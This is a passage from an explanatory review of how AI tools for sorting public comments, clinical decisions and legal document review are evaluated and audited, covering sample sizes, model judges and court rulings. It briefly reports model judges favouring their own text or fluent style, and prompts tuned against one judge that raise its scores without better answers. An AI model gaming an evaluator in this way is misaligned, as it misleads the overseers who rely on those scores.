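| Migratory bird permits | 287 | 80.8% | 17.9% | 26 | 49.8% | 48.9% |
| Western solar plan | 1,198 | 72.7% | 23.5% | 62 | 35.7% | 50.7% |
| All | 1,616 | 73.7% | 23.1% | – | 38.1% | 49.9% |

They conclude that the outputs are comparable to those of experts, with potentially less variance and greater precision, but the figures only partly support this.

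The quote precision is respectable, but it depends on how much text the experts marked. In one excerpt in the paper, the expert marked the whole passage, so any sentence the model quoted from it would have counted as correct.

The researchers offer four possible reasons for the low quote recall. The model may lose track of details in long letters, or it may tend to pick too few quotations. Its task was also narrower than the experts', and some experts mark long passages to be safe. The first two would mean that the application misses concerns, while the last two would be mostly harmless. Recall fell as letters got longer, which fits the first reason but doesn't rule out the others. To check whether the application misses concerns, an expert could read the unquoted passages in some long letters and count the concerns that appear nowhere in the output.

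The category figures are harder to excuse because they don't depend on the length of a quotation. For each letter, the application found about half of the categories the experts had assigned, and about 62% of the categories it assigned were not among theirs. Raab's group argue that, with so many categories, these errors suggest the application confused similar ones. Precision fell as the number of categories rose. Recall didn't, though the detailed instructions for the solar plan's 62 categories may have helped. Precision was also low partly because the application could put one sentence in several categories, while the experts put each passage in only one.

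It would help to know how often two experts agree. If they chose the same categories only half the time, 50% recall would be excellent. The researchers do report that the experts' passages varied in length about twice as much as the model's quotations. But consistent length is weak evidence of quality, because a program that always quoted the first sentence would also be consistent.

CommentNEPA therefore looks useful for a first list of the public's main concerns, but using it to decide which concerns an agency never reads would be risky. A lawyer in the pump case could not accept a tool that found only half of the relevant documents.

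The group left expert feedback out of these runs to get a baseline, so the critique steps had not been adjusted to match what experts want. The runs did not test the framework's central claim, that a few ratings can improve a workflow during use. The group lists as an open question whether expert feedback improves the system.

Later reports don't fill this gap. Route Fifty's *How a national lab is using data and AI* (2025) describes a trial of CommentNEPA at several agencies, in which users could see which comments it drew on and make changes. PNNL's *PermitAI*, a more recent set of slides, claims that in more than ten real cases the tool sorted comments "generally similarly to SMEs" (subject-matter experts) and saved 94% of the time on average. The slides don't give error rates or compare results before and after feedback, and it is unclear whether the 94% accounts for the time an expert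 would need to look for missed concerns. PNNL's list of the project's publications through April 2026 includes no later study of CommentNEPA.

### Can a critique step learn what experts want?

Some evidence from drug discovery suggests that a few expert ratings can improve a critique. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) added 20 expert-rated answers to a critique's prompt as examples and tested it on ten others. Agreement with the experts rose from 0.80 to 0.86, where 1 means identical scores, but disagreements on completeness fell only from seven to five. Ten answers are too few for a reliable estimate, and a better critique doesn't necessarily improve the step it rates.

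Disagreement among experts also limits how closely a learned critique can match their judgments. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports agreement of 0.47 to 0.71 between model judges and doctors for complex reasoning about diagnosis and safety. Doctors agreed with one another at 0.57 to 0.73, so even a critique that matched one doctor perfectly would often disagree with another.

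Results in law look similar. In *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026), three legal experts rated how well a model had extracted the facts relevant to sentencing in 200 cases. Three language models also rated the extractions. Qwen3-32B's agreement with the experts came closest to the experts' agreement with one another, while GPT-4o did worse, perhaps because it was trained on less Chinese legal text. Agreement was measured by correlation, so a model that rated everything two points too high could still score well. That error would matter little when choosing the best of three drafts, but a lot if the software accepted any draft above a fixed rating.

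Agreement with an expert is a poor goal if the expert is biased. PNNL's experts call one another "lumpers" or "splitters", depending on whether they mark long passages or short ones. If only lumpers gave ratings, the critique would learn to reward long quotations, which would do little harm. But if the only reviewer in a benefits office distrusted people with chronic pain, she might give higher ratings to summaries that stress gaps in their accounts. The critique would learn to do the same, and the software would then favour prompts that produce such summaries for every claimant, including those whose files she never opens. The squared gap would shrink, so the office's own measure would show an improvement. A second reviewer who didn't share the bias could reveal the problem by independently rating some of the same summaries.

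A critique can also reward style. A fluent summary that omits an allergy may get a better rating than a clumsy one that includes it. The revision loop makes this more likely, because it produces several versions and keeps the one the critique rates highest. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites research in which model judges favoured their own text. It also cites two small judges whose ratings were highly repeatable but only weakly related to those of a human panel, so a consistent critique isn't necessarily a good one.

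*Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026) found that tuning prompts against a model judge raised the scores of answers to legal questions, but the gains carried over unevenly to other model judges. This suggests that the higher scores partly reflected the first judge's preferences rather than better legal answers.

Experts can limit these problems by continuing to rate a random sample of outputs, including ones the critique rated highly. They can also rate completeness separately, which the framework allows, so that good style can't make up for missing facts. The critique's written explanations may help them notice odd ratings, though they may not describe what produced the rating. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) notes that even the best model judges deviate systematically from people,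 and that people need to stay involved because their expectations change.

### Learning from comments and corrections

Software can learn from a rating of 0.4 that a summary was poor, but a comment such as "you left out the penicillin allergy" also identifies what to fix. Raab's group tried having a model write new prompts based on old ones and their feedback, but the model often repeated the best prompt or mixed parts of its own instructions into the new one. They settled for writing each new prompt from scratch.

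In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) had more success with written feedback. Their software runs a prompt on a few cases and collects the outputs, scores and any comments. A language model reads these, works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt scores better on the same cases, the software tests it on a larger set. The software then chooses the next prompt to revise from those that did best on at least one case, so a prompt that is unusually good with kidney patients can be chosen even if its average score is mediocre.

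Across six tasks, GEPA did 6% better on average than a common method of retraining the model, with as few as one thirty-fifth of the trial runs. Retraining took 24,000 runs, so GEPA would have needed almost 700 even in the most favourable comparison, and each run needs a score. A program can score maths answers in very little time, but a doctor would need weeks to score 700 drafts. Agrawal and colleagues point out that GEPA can also use explanations from human graders, but none of their six tasks was medical or legal.

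*Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (2026) applies GEPA to finding errors in clinical notes. GPT-5's accuracy rose by 9.5 percentage points on new notes from the source used for tuning, and by 15.2 points on notes from a different source. The second result suggests that the improvement wasn't specific to one set of notes. However, the correct answers came from an existing test set, so the results don't show that a few comments from busy doctors would be enough to tune the prompt.

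Revising a prompt can also make it worse. *A Multi-Agent Pipeline for Source-Grounded Synthetic Note Generation from Longitudinal Structured EHR* (2026) reports revising a prompt three times after studying its failures on 155 visits by ten patients. The share of notes that passed the developers' checks fell from 88.4% to 83.9% after the first revision, then rose to 91.6% and 94.2%. Without testing the first revision, the developers might have kept a change that made seven more notes fail. They tested every version on the same ten patients they had used to study failures, so the final figure is probably too optimistic for new patients.

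*Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) warns that these methods can turn one striking case into a broad rule. For example, a doctor's angry comment about one missed allergy could lead to a prompt that makes the model list every mention of an allergy in every summary, even allergies that later tests ruled out. The next doctor would then have to search the list for the important one.

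Doctors edit drafts anyway, so their corrections seem the easiest feedback to collect, but some depend on information the model never had. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied 30,000 patient visits for which an AI scribe had drafted the notes. They estimate that more than 45% of the notes that clinicians edited contained at least one change with no support in what the model had been given. Such a change can be correct, as when the pneumonia patient mentions his penicillin allergy at the bedside and the doctor adds it to the summary. But a model trained on her edit without access to that conversation may learn that good summaries mention a penicillin allergy and start inventing them.

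Because real edits are confidential, Jeong and colleagues tested this on simulated ones, adjusting model-written summaries of 5,821 hospital stays to match the doctors' own. Training on all the edits brought the summaries closer to what doctors write but increased the unsupported content. When the group first filtered out unsupported edits and those that reflected personal taste, they kept much of the gain and largely avoided the increase in unsupported content. They retrained small models rather than changing prompts, but the same problem could easily affect a framework that infers ratings from edits, as Raab proposed. A prompt would get a bad rating when the summary left out information that was missing from the model's input.

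### Rules and probabilities that a reviewer can read

Another approach leaves less of the decision to generated text. In *Medical Heuristic Learning*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) have a language model write the decision rules as a short computer program. A rule might check whether a patient is at least 65 and has a systolic blood pressure below 90. The model gets statistics from past patients and suggests medically plausible thresholds. It drafts the rules, then makes small changes in response to errors, and the software keeps the valid versions. The finished program runs without a language model, so it always gives the same answer for the same patient data, and a doctor who disagrees with a threshold can change that line.

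Xu and colleagues report that the method's accuracy was comparable to that of leading methods, and that its advantages were clearest when there were few patients or the outcome was rare. But the method needs data already in columns, so it would miss an allergy mentioned only in an old letter. A language model could first copy such facts into columns, but experts would then have to check the copying.

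Forcha and colleagues divide the work in this way in CLAIMGATE, their prototype for checking statements about the law. An earlier version asked the model directly whether a rule supported or contradicted a claim. In the later version, the model restates the claim, picks one of the retrieved rules, quotes it, and says whether the two match. Ordinary code then turns this into a verdict. On 141 test claims, serious errors (calling a true claim false or the reverse) fell from 13 to 5, while accuracy stayed about the same at 80%. The new version was also more cautious, and caught 39 of the 59 false claims, down from 45. The researchers credit the use of code for the verdict, but they introduced the restating and quoting at the same time, so it is unclear which change accounts for most of the improvement. With the new version, a reviewer can see whether the model misread the claim, chose the wrong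 rule, or compared them badly.

*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents Decision2Care, a system for emergency patients. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every option on a list, such as the tests to order or the diseases the patient might have, instead of generating a decision as text. Ordinary code then applies fixed rules to these probabilities. For instance, it takes the most probable action, and it orders a particular blood test if the probability that the patient needs it is at least 0.5.

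One patient had abdominal pain soon after surgeons removed her gallbladder. From the history alone, the system gave an inflamed gallbladder a probability of 0.89, although she no longer had one, and a blood clot in the lung only 0.05. The probability of a clot, which was the correct diagnosis, rose to 0.45 after an abdominal scan and 0.96 after a chest scan. A reviewer can see when the assessment changed and which result changed it, then remove that result and rerun the step in seconds. When the researchers removed two pancreatic enzyme tests from the records of pancreatitis patients who had taken them, accuracy fell by 54 percentage points, so the diagnoses did depend on those tests.

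Decision2Care diagnosed 86.5% of 546 past admissions correctly. A conventional agent, which writes out its reasoning and requests, scored between 86.1% and 91.7%, depending on its underlying model. Decision2Care took about two seconds per patient, while the agent took more than 90. It cost $1.31 for all the patients, compared with $20 to $80 for the agent. These savings are less important than they sound, because the most accurate agent would have diagnosed about 28 more patients correctly for about $78 extra, which a hospital would gladly pay. The argument for Decision2Care therefore rests mainly on how easily people can review it.

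Bao and colleagues also used the system's confidence to decide which cases a clinician should see. At a threshold of 0.70, the system kept 269 cases and got 265 of them right. It referred the other 277 to clinicians, including 67 of its 71 errors. Clinicians would thus review about half of the cases, and the system had been right on about three-quarters of those. The conventional agents identified doubtful cases about as well, but only after working through each case five times.

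Each of the four confident errors was traced to a single imaging report. In one case, an ultrasound report described findings "compatible with acute cholecystitis", an inflamed gallbladder, and the system adopted this diagnosis although the patient had pancreatitis. When the report was removed in each case, the system got three of the four right. A rule that sends a case to a clinician whenever one report decides the diagnosis would also flag many correct diagnoses, because many of those depend on one scan too.

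Every result comes from past records, and the diagnoses come from a single hospital. Nobody has tested whether a confidence of 0.70 means the same thing at other hospitals. The system answers an average of 233 questions per patient, more than any doctor will read, so a usable display would have to pick out the few that changed the result. The fixed lists prevent the model from inventing a test, but they also prevent it from suggesting a sensible one that the designers left out. Decision2Care doesn't learn from expert ratings, so to correct it, staff would have to reword a question, add an option or change a threshold, and then test it again.

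### Fixed steps or agents?

The fixed steps that Raab and colleagues prefer are easier to audit and also make better use of expert ratings. A hundred outputs of the same step are comparable, so experts can rate five of them and learn something about the other 95. If an agent takes a hundred different routes, many of its steps have no close counterpart in the other runs, and a critique that works for one step may not work for another.

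The case for agents is strongest when the next step depends on the last result. A fixed sequence that gave every patient with abdominal pain an abdominal scan and then stopped would have missed the clot in the lung. Its designers could add a chest scan for everyone, but that would expose some patients to unnecessary radiation. They could instead try to write a branch for every combination of findings, but this soon becomes unmanageable. Legal research also proceeds step by step, since one ruling leads to another. An agent that followed citations might have found the recent appeal ruling that the pump manufacturer's lawyer missed.

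Even PNNL uses both. Its slides describe a trial in which 19 experts assessed general-purpose coding agents for drafting sections of environmental reviews. The experts thought the agents could save one to five hours per subsection, or up to about 15% of the drafting time. Agents suit drafting fairly well because an expert will rewrite the draft anyway. But if software sorts a comment into the wrong category, people might not look at it again.

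A hospital or law firm can't rely on a label like "agentic" to know what kind of system it is buying. Raab's talk calls CommentNEPA "agentic", although code fixes the order of its steps. Buyers would learn more by asking what chooses the next step, what the options are, and whether anyone can undo the result.

Fixed steps are the better choice for sorting 127,000 pathology reports or 200,000 company documents, because the task is the same each time and errors are easy to overlook. An agent that chooses from a limited list, as Decision2Care does, keeps much of the flexibility needed for diagnosis and legal research and leaves a record that reviewers can compare across cases. With either design, a person should still approve giving a drug or filing a brief. Reviewers can also use the records to see when a fixed design no longer fits. If doctors keep leaving the workflow to order the same extra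 test, the designers have probably left out a step.

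## How many cases must experts check?

An expert who rates five of a step's 100 outputs may help the software find a better prompt, but she learns little about how often the step goes wrong. If 44 of the 100 outputs contained an error, she would have about a 5% chance of picking five with no errors. How many she needs to read depends on what she wants to claim about the rest.

### What a clean sample proves

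Suppose a pharmacist checks 300 randomly chosen summaries and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of 300 good summaries in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At any higher error rate, that chance would be smaller. Statisticians therefore put the 95% upper limit on the error rate at about 1%. A shortcut called the rule of three puts this limit at about 3 ÷ n when n random cases contain no errors.

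| Cases checked, no errors found | 95% upper limit | Working days needed at 20 cases a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3% | 5 |
| 300 | 1% | 15 |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 75 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 150 |

The number of cases experts check matters far more than the share of the total. A pharmacist who checks 300 summaries learns nearly as much about a set of 300,000 as about a set of 3,000, if she chooses them at random and can recognise errors. If she reads only Monday morning's summaries, she learns little about patients who arrive at night.

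Rare errors easily escape this kind of check. If a hospital's model writes 1,000 summaries a day and one of them omits a dangerous allergy, a clinician who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of drawing the bad one each day. On average, she sees one about every 50 days, while about 49 others reach doctors unchecked. She has a 36% chance of seeing none in 50 days and a 13% chance of seeing none in 100.

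Checking 40 summaries a day would halve the wait but still let 96% of the bad ones through. Random sampling can measure an error rate, but it is a poor way to stop individual errors. For an error this serious, the hospital needs to check every case, for example with ordinary code that compares each summary with the allergy list in the patient's record.

### The cancer registry's audit

British Columbia's cancer registry wanted to know whether its models sorted pathology reports about as well as its registrars. Gondara and colleagues designed the audit like a clinical trial, using an equivalence test. An ordinary test assumes that models and registrars perform equally well and checks for evidence of a difference. An audit of only 30 reports would probably find none, so the models would pass. An equivalence test assumes that they differ by at least a set margin, and the models pass only if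 the data rule this out, so they tend to fail when the audit covers too few reports.

The registry chose a margin of two percentage points and calculated the sample size with this formula:

N = 2 × [(z₁ + z₂) ÷ δ]² × p × (1 − p)

Here δ is the margin, 0.02, and p is the registrars' expected accuracy, 0.98, which came from earlier estimates. The value z₁ limits the risk of passing models that are too different, and z₂ limits the risk of failing models that are good enough. The registry's choices made both 1.96. Their sum divided by 0.02 is 196. Squaring that gives 38,416, doubling gives 76,832, and multiplying by 0.98 × 0.02 gives 1,506 reports. Because the formula divides by the square of the margin, a margin of one point would have required about 6,000 reports, and a margin of five points only 241.

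Registrars had one minute to classify each report and could not see whether software had already classified it. In its tests, the model then in use had correctly classified 98% of reportable tumours and 90% of non-reportable ones. In the audit, those figures were 85% and 70%. At 89,000 true reports a year, the model would miss about 13,000 instead of 1,800.

The main cause was the training data. To cover every kind of non-reportable tumour, staff had included far more of the rare kinds than laboratories send. The test reports came from the same selection, so the tests couldn't reveal the problem. The model was also needlessly complicated, with cut-offs tuned to that selection.

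The registry replaced it with the two simpler models it uses now, which were trained on randomly chosen reports. In tests on 30,400 reports from three different years, the new models correctly classified 98% of reportable tumours and 92% of non-reportable ones. The registry repeated the audit, and they passed.

Gondara and colleagues give no separate figures for the second audit, saying only that the results mirrored the tests. An accuracy of 92% would be six points below the 98% they assumed for registrars, so the models presumably passed because of their results on the reportable tumours. Those tumours matter more to the registry, but a reader told that the models are "equivalent to experts" could easily miss the distinction.

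The registry now spreads the audit over the year, at about 126 reports a month. At a 2% error rate, a month's batch would contain two or three errors. A collapse like the first model's would produce about 20 or more and be obvious at once. If the error rate doubled to 4%, the batch would contain about five errors, but even at the old rate, about one month in nine would have five or more by chance, so the registry might need several months to notice the change.

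### Blind reviewers and disagreement

If the labels had not been hidden, the audit could have been too favourable. Suppose a model is wrong on 10 of 100 reports, and a registrar who can see its answers accepts five of the wrong ones. She will record only five errors, half the true number. In *Performance Assessment Strategies for Language Model Applications in Healthcare*, Garcia, Sidulova and Badano (2025) recommend blinding and randomisation for this reason. They were FDA researchers but did not write on the agency's behalf.

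A reviewer judging a summary is harder to blind, because she has to read it. She could first list the facts in the patient's record that any good summary must contain, before opening the model's version. This would also help her notice omissions.

Blinded experts can still be wrong or disagree with each other. Lawyers often measure agreement by overlap, the number of documents both reviewers call relevant divided by the number at least one of them calls relevant. If two lawyers each select 100 documents and have 50 in common, the overlap is 50/150, or 0.33. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) collects earlier results in which the overlap between professional reviewers ranged from 0.16 to 0.35. When one expert judged the same documents at different times, the overlap between his own judgments was 0.60 to 0.81.

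Medical reviewers disagree too. Garcia and colleagues cite a study of model-written hospital summaries in which readers agreed 85% of the time on whether the facts supported a sentence.

An audit that treats one expert's answers as correct counts her mistakes and personal preferences as the model's errors. It also misses any error that both she and the model make. A registry could have two registrars read each sampled report independently and a third settle the differences, which takes at least twice as much expert time. A faster option is to have a second registrar read only a random part of the sample, then publish how often the registrars agree with each other alongside how often the model agrees with them. If two registrars agree on 95% of reports and the model agrees with each of them on 95%, saying that the model is wrong on 5% of reports would be misleading.

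### Sampling the discarded pile

Lawyers sample the documents the software has discarded to look for relevant ones. Suppose that in the pump lawsuit the model discards 100,000 documents, and lawyers confirm that 3,600 of those it selected are relevant. To estimate how many relevant documents it missed, a lawyer reads a random sample of 1,500 discarded documents and finds six relevant ones.

1. Six out of 1,500 is 0.4%. Lawyers call this share the elusion rate.
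2. In the whole discarded pile, 0.4% of 100,000 is about 400 missed documents.
3. The model therefore found 3,600 of about 4,000 relevant documents, a recall of 90%.

Six is a small number, so another sample might easily have contained three or ten. The 95% range for the elusion rate is about 0.15% to 0.87%, or roughly 150 to 870 missed documents, which puts recall between 81% and 96%.

The estimate is also sensitive to the lawyer's own mistakes. If she wrongly marked 1% of the irrelevant documents as relevant, she would add about 15 false finds to the six real ones. The company would then estimate 1,400 missed documents and a recall of 72%. Since she would have marked only 21 documents as relevant, a colleague could quickly check them all.

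A model can have a low elusion rate and still miss a large share of the relevant documents. If the lawyers had found only 400 relevant documents instead of 3,600, the same 0.4% would mean the model had missed half of the relevant documents. The two sides in a lawsuit should therefore look at recall as well.

### What the courts have accepted

US courts approved this kind of sampling years before language models, for technology-assisted review, in which software learns from lawyers' decisions on some documents and predicts their decisions on the rest. *Da Silva Moore* (2012) is usually cited as the first such ruling. According to Decover, a company that sells legal software, the court approved a plan with a random baseline of 2,399 documents and a final random sample of the discards. Three years later, the same judge called it "black letter law" that courts will permit the technology when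 the side handing over documents wants to use it.

The most detailed of these plans comes from *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois. A party that used such software had to draw 3,000 documents at random: 500 that its review had found relevant, 500 that human reviewers had rejected and 2,000 that the software had excluded from human review. A lawyer who knew the case then judged the mixed documents without knowing which group each came from. Mixing matters because a reviewer who knows that documents have already been set aside may expect to find nothing relevant in them.

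The party estimated recall by scaling each result up to the size of its pile. The court considered recall of 70% to 80% consistent with an adequate review, but recall alone did not decide whether the review was adequate. The other side also received the relevant documents in the sample that the review had missed, except privileged ones such as a client's exchanges with its lawyers. It could then argue about how important the missed documents were. One missed email in which someone admits a defect can matter more than 400 duplicate invoices. The court applied the same standard to purely human review, for which the sample included 2,500 of the rejected documents.

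Courts have not agreed on one measure or sample size. Federal courts have rarely explained what counts as a successful search, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, which has three authors from the software company Relativity. In a 2024 case against Uber, for example, the court required disclosure of recall but set no minimum.

In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), the parties disagreed over whether to measure recall or elusion, according to the law firm Sidley. The plaintiffs wanted 98% confidence with a margin of error of two percentage points, while OpenAI proposed 95% with a margin of five. By the standard formula, the plaintiffs' proposal requires a sample of about 3,400 documents and OpenAI's requires 385.

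Parties can also agree on a limit that is too loose. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) describes the plan that a federal judge in California entered in *James v. Cerebras* in July. The discard sample must give 95% confidence with a margin of two points, which takes up to about 2,400 documents, and the parties expect an elusion rate of no more than 3%. In the pump case, a 3% rate would mean 3,000 missed documents and a recall of only 55%. How strict this limit is in *James* depends on how many relevant documents the review finds.

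The first rulings on language models have largely followed the older cases. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn* (June 2026), LinkedIn used Relativity's language-model tool, aiR, to make the final decision on each document's relevance, and lawyers checked samples of each type of result. The plaintiffs did not object, but they asked for the elusion estimates. Berman, Ghavi and colleagues (2026) explain in *When the AI Is the Reviewer* that the court refused because the plaintiffs had not identified a specific deficiency in what LinkedIn handed over.

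That condition is hard to meet, since the plaintiffs can't see the discards and the elusion rate is the best evidence of a deficiency. The court had practical reasons for it, because lawsuits would take even longer if each side could routinely audit the other's search. DLA Piper (2026) still advises companies that recall, precision and elusion are important to a defensible review.

LinkedIn had also used 25 search terms to reduce the collection before running aiR on it, and the court allowed this. A sample of the documents aiR discarded would not include any that the search terms had already removed, just as the registry's audit could not find tumours that eMaRC missed.

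Two days later, a court in the same district was more demanding in *FTC v. Uber*, ordering the company to hand over a random sample of the training documents that its reviewers had marked as not relevant. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal Magistrate Judge Treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR Workflow as TAR* notes that the *Schulte* order settled several discovery disputes, so it is a modest basis for a general rule.

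### How well do language models find documents?

Ahmadia and colleagues quote a 2025 magazine article saying that models in early studies found over 95% of relevant documents. More recent figures are lower. In *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, Keeling, Mangum and colleagues (2026) compared aiR's decisions with human reviewers' decisions and reported 89% recall and 85% precision. Results were more mixed when the tool had to sort documents by legal issue.

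A later study by Keeling and others at the law firm Redgrave drew more attention because the model appeared to beat people. Among 45,004 documents from opioid litigation, aiR found 88% of the relevant ones. Older software working with a review team, which Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* describes as having 24 people, found 64%. An expert provided the right answers for a random sample of 1,000 documents, but only 73 of these were relevant, so the 95% ranges are wide, at 78% to 94% for aiR and 52% to 75% for the team.

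Cormack and Grossman argue that the comparison is unfair because a document counted as found by the older process only if junior lawyers also judged it relevant, while aiR's selections did not need their approval. The junior lawyers had rejected 34% of the documents that the expert called relevant, so no process that needed their approval could have found much more than 66%. When Cormack and Grossman applied this requirement to both, the older process found 64% and aiR 59.5%. Without it, the older software found 97% and aiR 88%, though reviewing enough documents to reach 97% would probably have cost too much.

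Their criticism seems right, so the 24-point gap mostly measures disagreement between the expert and the junior lawyers. They also found that an older machine-learning method, trained on 2,000 of the junior lawyers' decisions, did about as well as aiR. However, Cormack and Grossman developed that method themselves, and the data come from a single, heavily publicised dispute with one set of prompts. aiR's precision was 29% in the study, compared with 85% in the earlier one, so a law firm can't assume that published figures will apply to its next case.

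### Adding a model's ratings to the experts'

A second model can rate every output at little cost, as the critique step does when it helps to choose prompts. Its ratings can also make an audit more precise if experts rate a random sample of the same outputs and the auditors correct for the difference between the model's ratings and the experts'. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference.

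Suppose the model rater finds errors in 4% of all summaries. In the random sample that experts also read, the model finds errors in 5% and the experts in 8%. The model's figure for the sample is three points too low, so the corrected estimate for all summaries is 4% + (8% − 5%) = 7%. This is lower than the experts' 8% because, by the model's ratings, the sample happened to contain a larger share of bad summaries than the full set.

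The general formula in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) includes a weight, λ, for how far to trust the model:

estimate = λ × (model's average on the other outputs) + experts' average − λ × (model's average on the experts' sample)

With λ = 0, the formula leaves out the model and gives the experts' 8%. With λ = 0.5 it gives 7.5%, and with λ = 1 it gives 7%. For any λ fixed in advance, the estimate is right on average even if the model is badly biased, because the experts' sample measures the bias. A well-chosen λ also makes the estimate at least as precise as one based on the experts' ratings alone.

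How much expert time model ratings save depends on how well they predict the experts' ratings. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) measures this with R², which is 0 if the model's ratings are useless as predictions and 1 if they are perfect. An audit that would otherwise need n expert ratings still needs about n × (1 − R²), even with unlimited model ratings. In one of Kim's examples, R² is 0.7 and the model rates 2,000 outputs, which reduces the expert ratings needed from 200 to 65. With an R² of 0.1 and 400 model ratings, the number falls only from 100 to 92.

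The savings tend to be small when errors are rare. Suppose that 1% of summaries contain a serious error, and that a model rater catches half of these and wrongly flags 1% of the good summaries. It agrees with the experts on 98.5% of summaries, mostly because so many summaries have nothing wrong with them, but its R² is only about 0.16. The hospital would still need at least 84% of the expert ratings.

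Kim criticises the common practice of testing a model rater against experts once and then relying on it alone. She cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between model and experts ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of a reply, so a rater that is reliable on one aspect may be nearly useless on another. An auditor also needs fresh expert ratings to correct the model's ratings. If a critique step was adjusted to match earlier expert ratings, its errors will probably be smaller on those cases than on others, and a correction based on them will be too small.

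The corrected 7% describes the whole collection, and you can't tell from it which summaries are wrong. It can help a hospital decide whether to keep using a tool, but not whether to trust a particular summary.

### Checking risky cases more often

A hospital may prefer its experts to focus on the outputs most likely to be wrong or to cause harm. This finds more errors to fix, but the raw results exaggerate the overall error rate. Suppose a model writes 10,000 summaries, 1,000 of them with low confidence. Experts check 300 of those and 300 of the other 9,000.

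| Group | Summaries | Checked | Errors found | Estimated errors in the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model unsure | 1,000 | 300 | 30 (10%) | 100 |
| Model confident | 9,000 | 300 | 3 (1%) | 90 |
| All | 10,000 | 600 | 33 (5.5%) | 190 (1.9%) |

The experts found errors in 5.5% of the summaries they read, but the estimated rate for all the summaries is 1.9%. The auditor calculates this estimate by weighting each summary the experts read by the number of summaries it represents, about 3 in the unsure group and 30 in the confident group. Finding one more summary with an error in the confident group would therefore add about 30 to the estimated total.

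Almost half of the estimated errors are in the group where the model was confident. If the experts had skipped that group, they could not have estimated those errors by weighting the other cases, because the cases they checked can't represent cases that had no chance of being selected. Every output should have a known chance of being checked, even if that chance is small.

Uneven sampling often improves precision only modestly, so the better reason to use it is to find serious errors sooner. Kim calculates that when a model rater predicts experts' ratings well for one group of cases (R² of 0.8) and poorly for another (0.1), shifting expert time towards the second group reduces the number of expert ratings needed by at most about 13%. With R² values of 0.6 and 0.3, the reduction is only about 2%.

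Auditors may also want to change the plan partway through, such as by checking more discharge summaries after finding two bad ones. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most prediction-powered methods assume that earlier results don't affect which cases are checked next. Newer versions allow for this dependence. A hospital without a statistician could keep checking a small random sample under a fixed plan and look for problems separately.

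### Checking each group of patients

A tool can have an acceptable overall error rate and still work badly for one group of patients. If it is wrong on 10% of summaries for patients who need an interpreter, and they make up 2% of patients, those errors add only 0.2 percentage points to the overall error rate. An audit of 1,506 cases would include about 30 of these patients, and even if all 30 summaries were correct, the upper limit on the group's error rate would be about 10%.

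To bring that limit down to 1%, the auditor needs about 300 clean cases from the group itself. Ten groups would require 3,000 cases, twice the registry's annual sample, so a hospital will probably have to start with groups where it has reason to expect trouble. It should also expect false alarms. At the usual 95% standard, about one in 20 groups with no real difference will look unusual by chance. A second sample from that group can show whether the problem is real.

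Gondara and colleagues cite differences between demographic groups as one reason to audit, but they report the registry's results only by tumour type. A model could therefore do worse on reports from one laboratory, or on tumours in children, without changing the published figures much.

### When an update makes an audit out of date

An audit no longer fully applies once the model version, prompt wording or search settings change. It can also go out of date when the software stays the same but its inputs or task change, for example when a laboratory adopts a new report format or the definition of a reportable tumour changes.

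The hospital can run the new version on cases that experts have already labelled, which takes no further expert time. If accuracy falls, the hospital can reject the update immediately. If accuracy doesn't fall, the result is encouraging but incomplete evidence, because developers may have tuned the new version on those same cases, and old cases can't reveal problems with new kinds of input.

When the output is a label, the hospital can also compare the two versions directly. Suppose they give different answers on 200 of 10,000 recent reports. Experts read those 200 without knowing which version gave which answer, and find the new version right on 120 and the old one right on 80. On the other 9,800 reports, the versions are either both right or both wrong, so the new version makes 40 fewer errors in total, which is an error rate 0.4 percentage points lower. This doesn't work for summaries,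 since two versions will almost never write the same text.

None of this helps if the hospital doesn't know about the update. Its contract can require the supplier to announce changes, and staff can run a fixed set of cases every week and investigate when the answers change more than they normally do between runs. In *James v. Cerebras*, the parties agreed to disclose the identity and version of each model, and to show any later change to a prompt within three business days. The hospital also needs to track changes to any model it uses as a rater. Garcia and colleagues warn that any error in the rater carries over into its assessment of the other model. After the rater changes, the hospital needs new expert ratings to correct the rater's assessments.

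Updates also limit how far an auditor can pool results over time. The registry's twelve monthly batches add up to 1,506 reports on one system only if the models stay the same all year. If the registry replaced the models at the end of June, it would have two audits of 753 reports each, and by its own formula each would have a margin of error of at least about 2.8 percentage points.

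## Do professionals catch the model's errors, and do explanations help?

An audit might establish that a hospital's model is wrong in 2% of cases, but how many of those errors reach patients depends on the doctors who approve the output. Researchers test how well professionals catch errors by showing them output known to be wrong and measuring how much worse their decisions become.

### Doctors who received flawed advice

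*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that directly tested whether doctors catch a model's errors. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and his colleagues ran the trial between June and August 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as the usual resources. Half of the doctors got the recommendations unaltered, while the other half got a set in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six.

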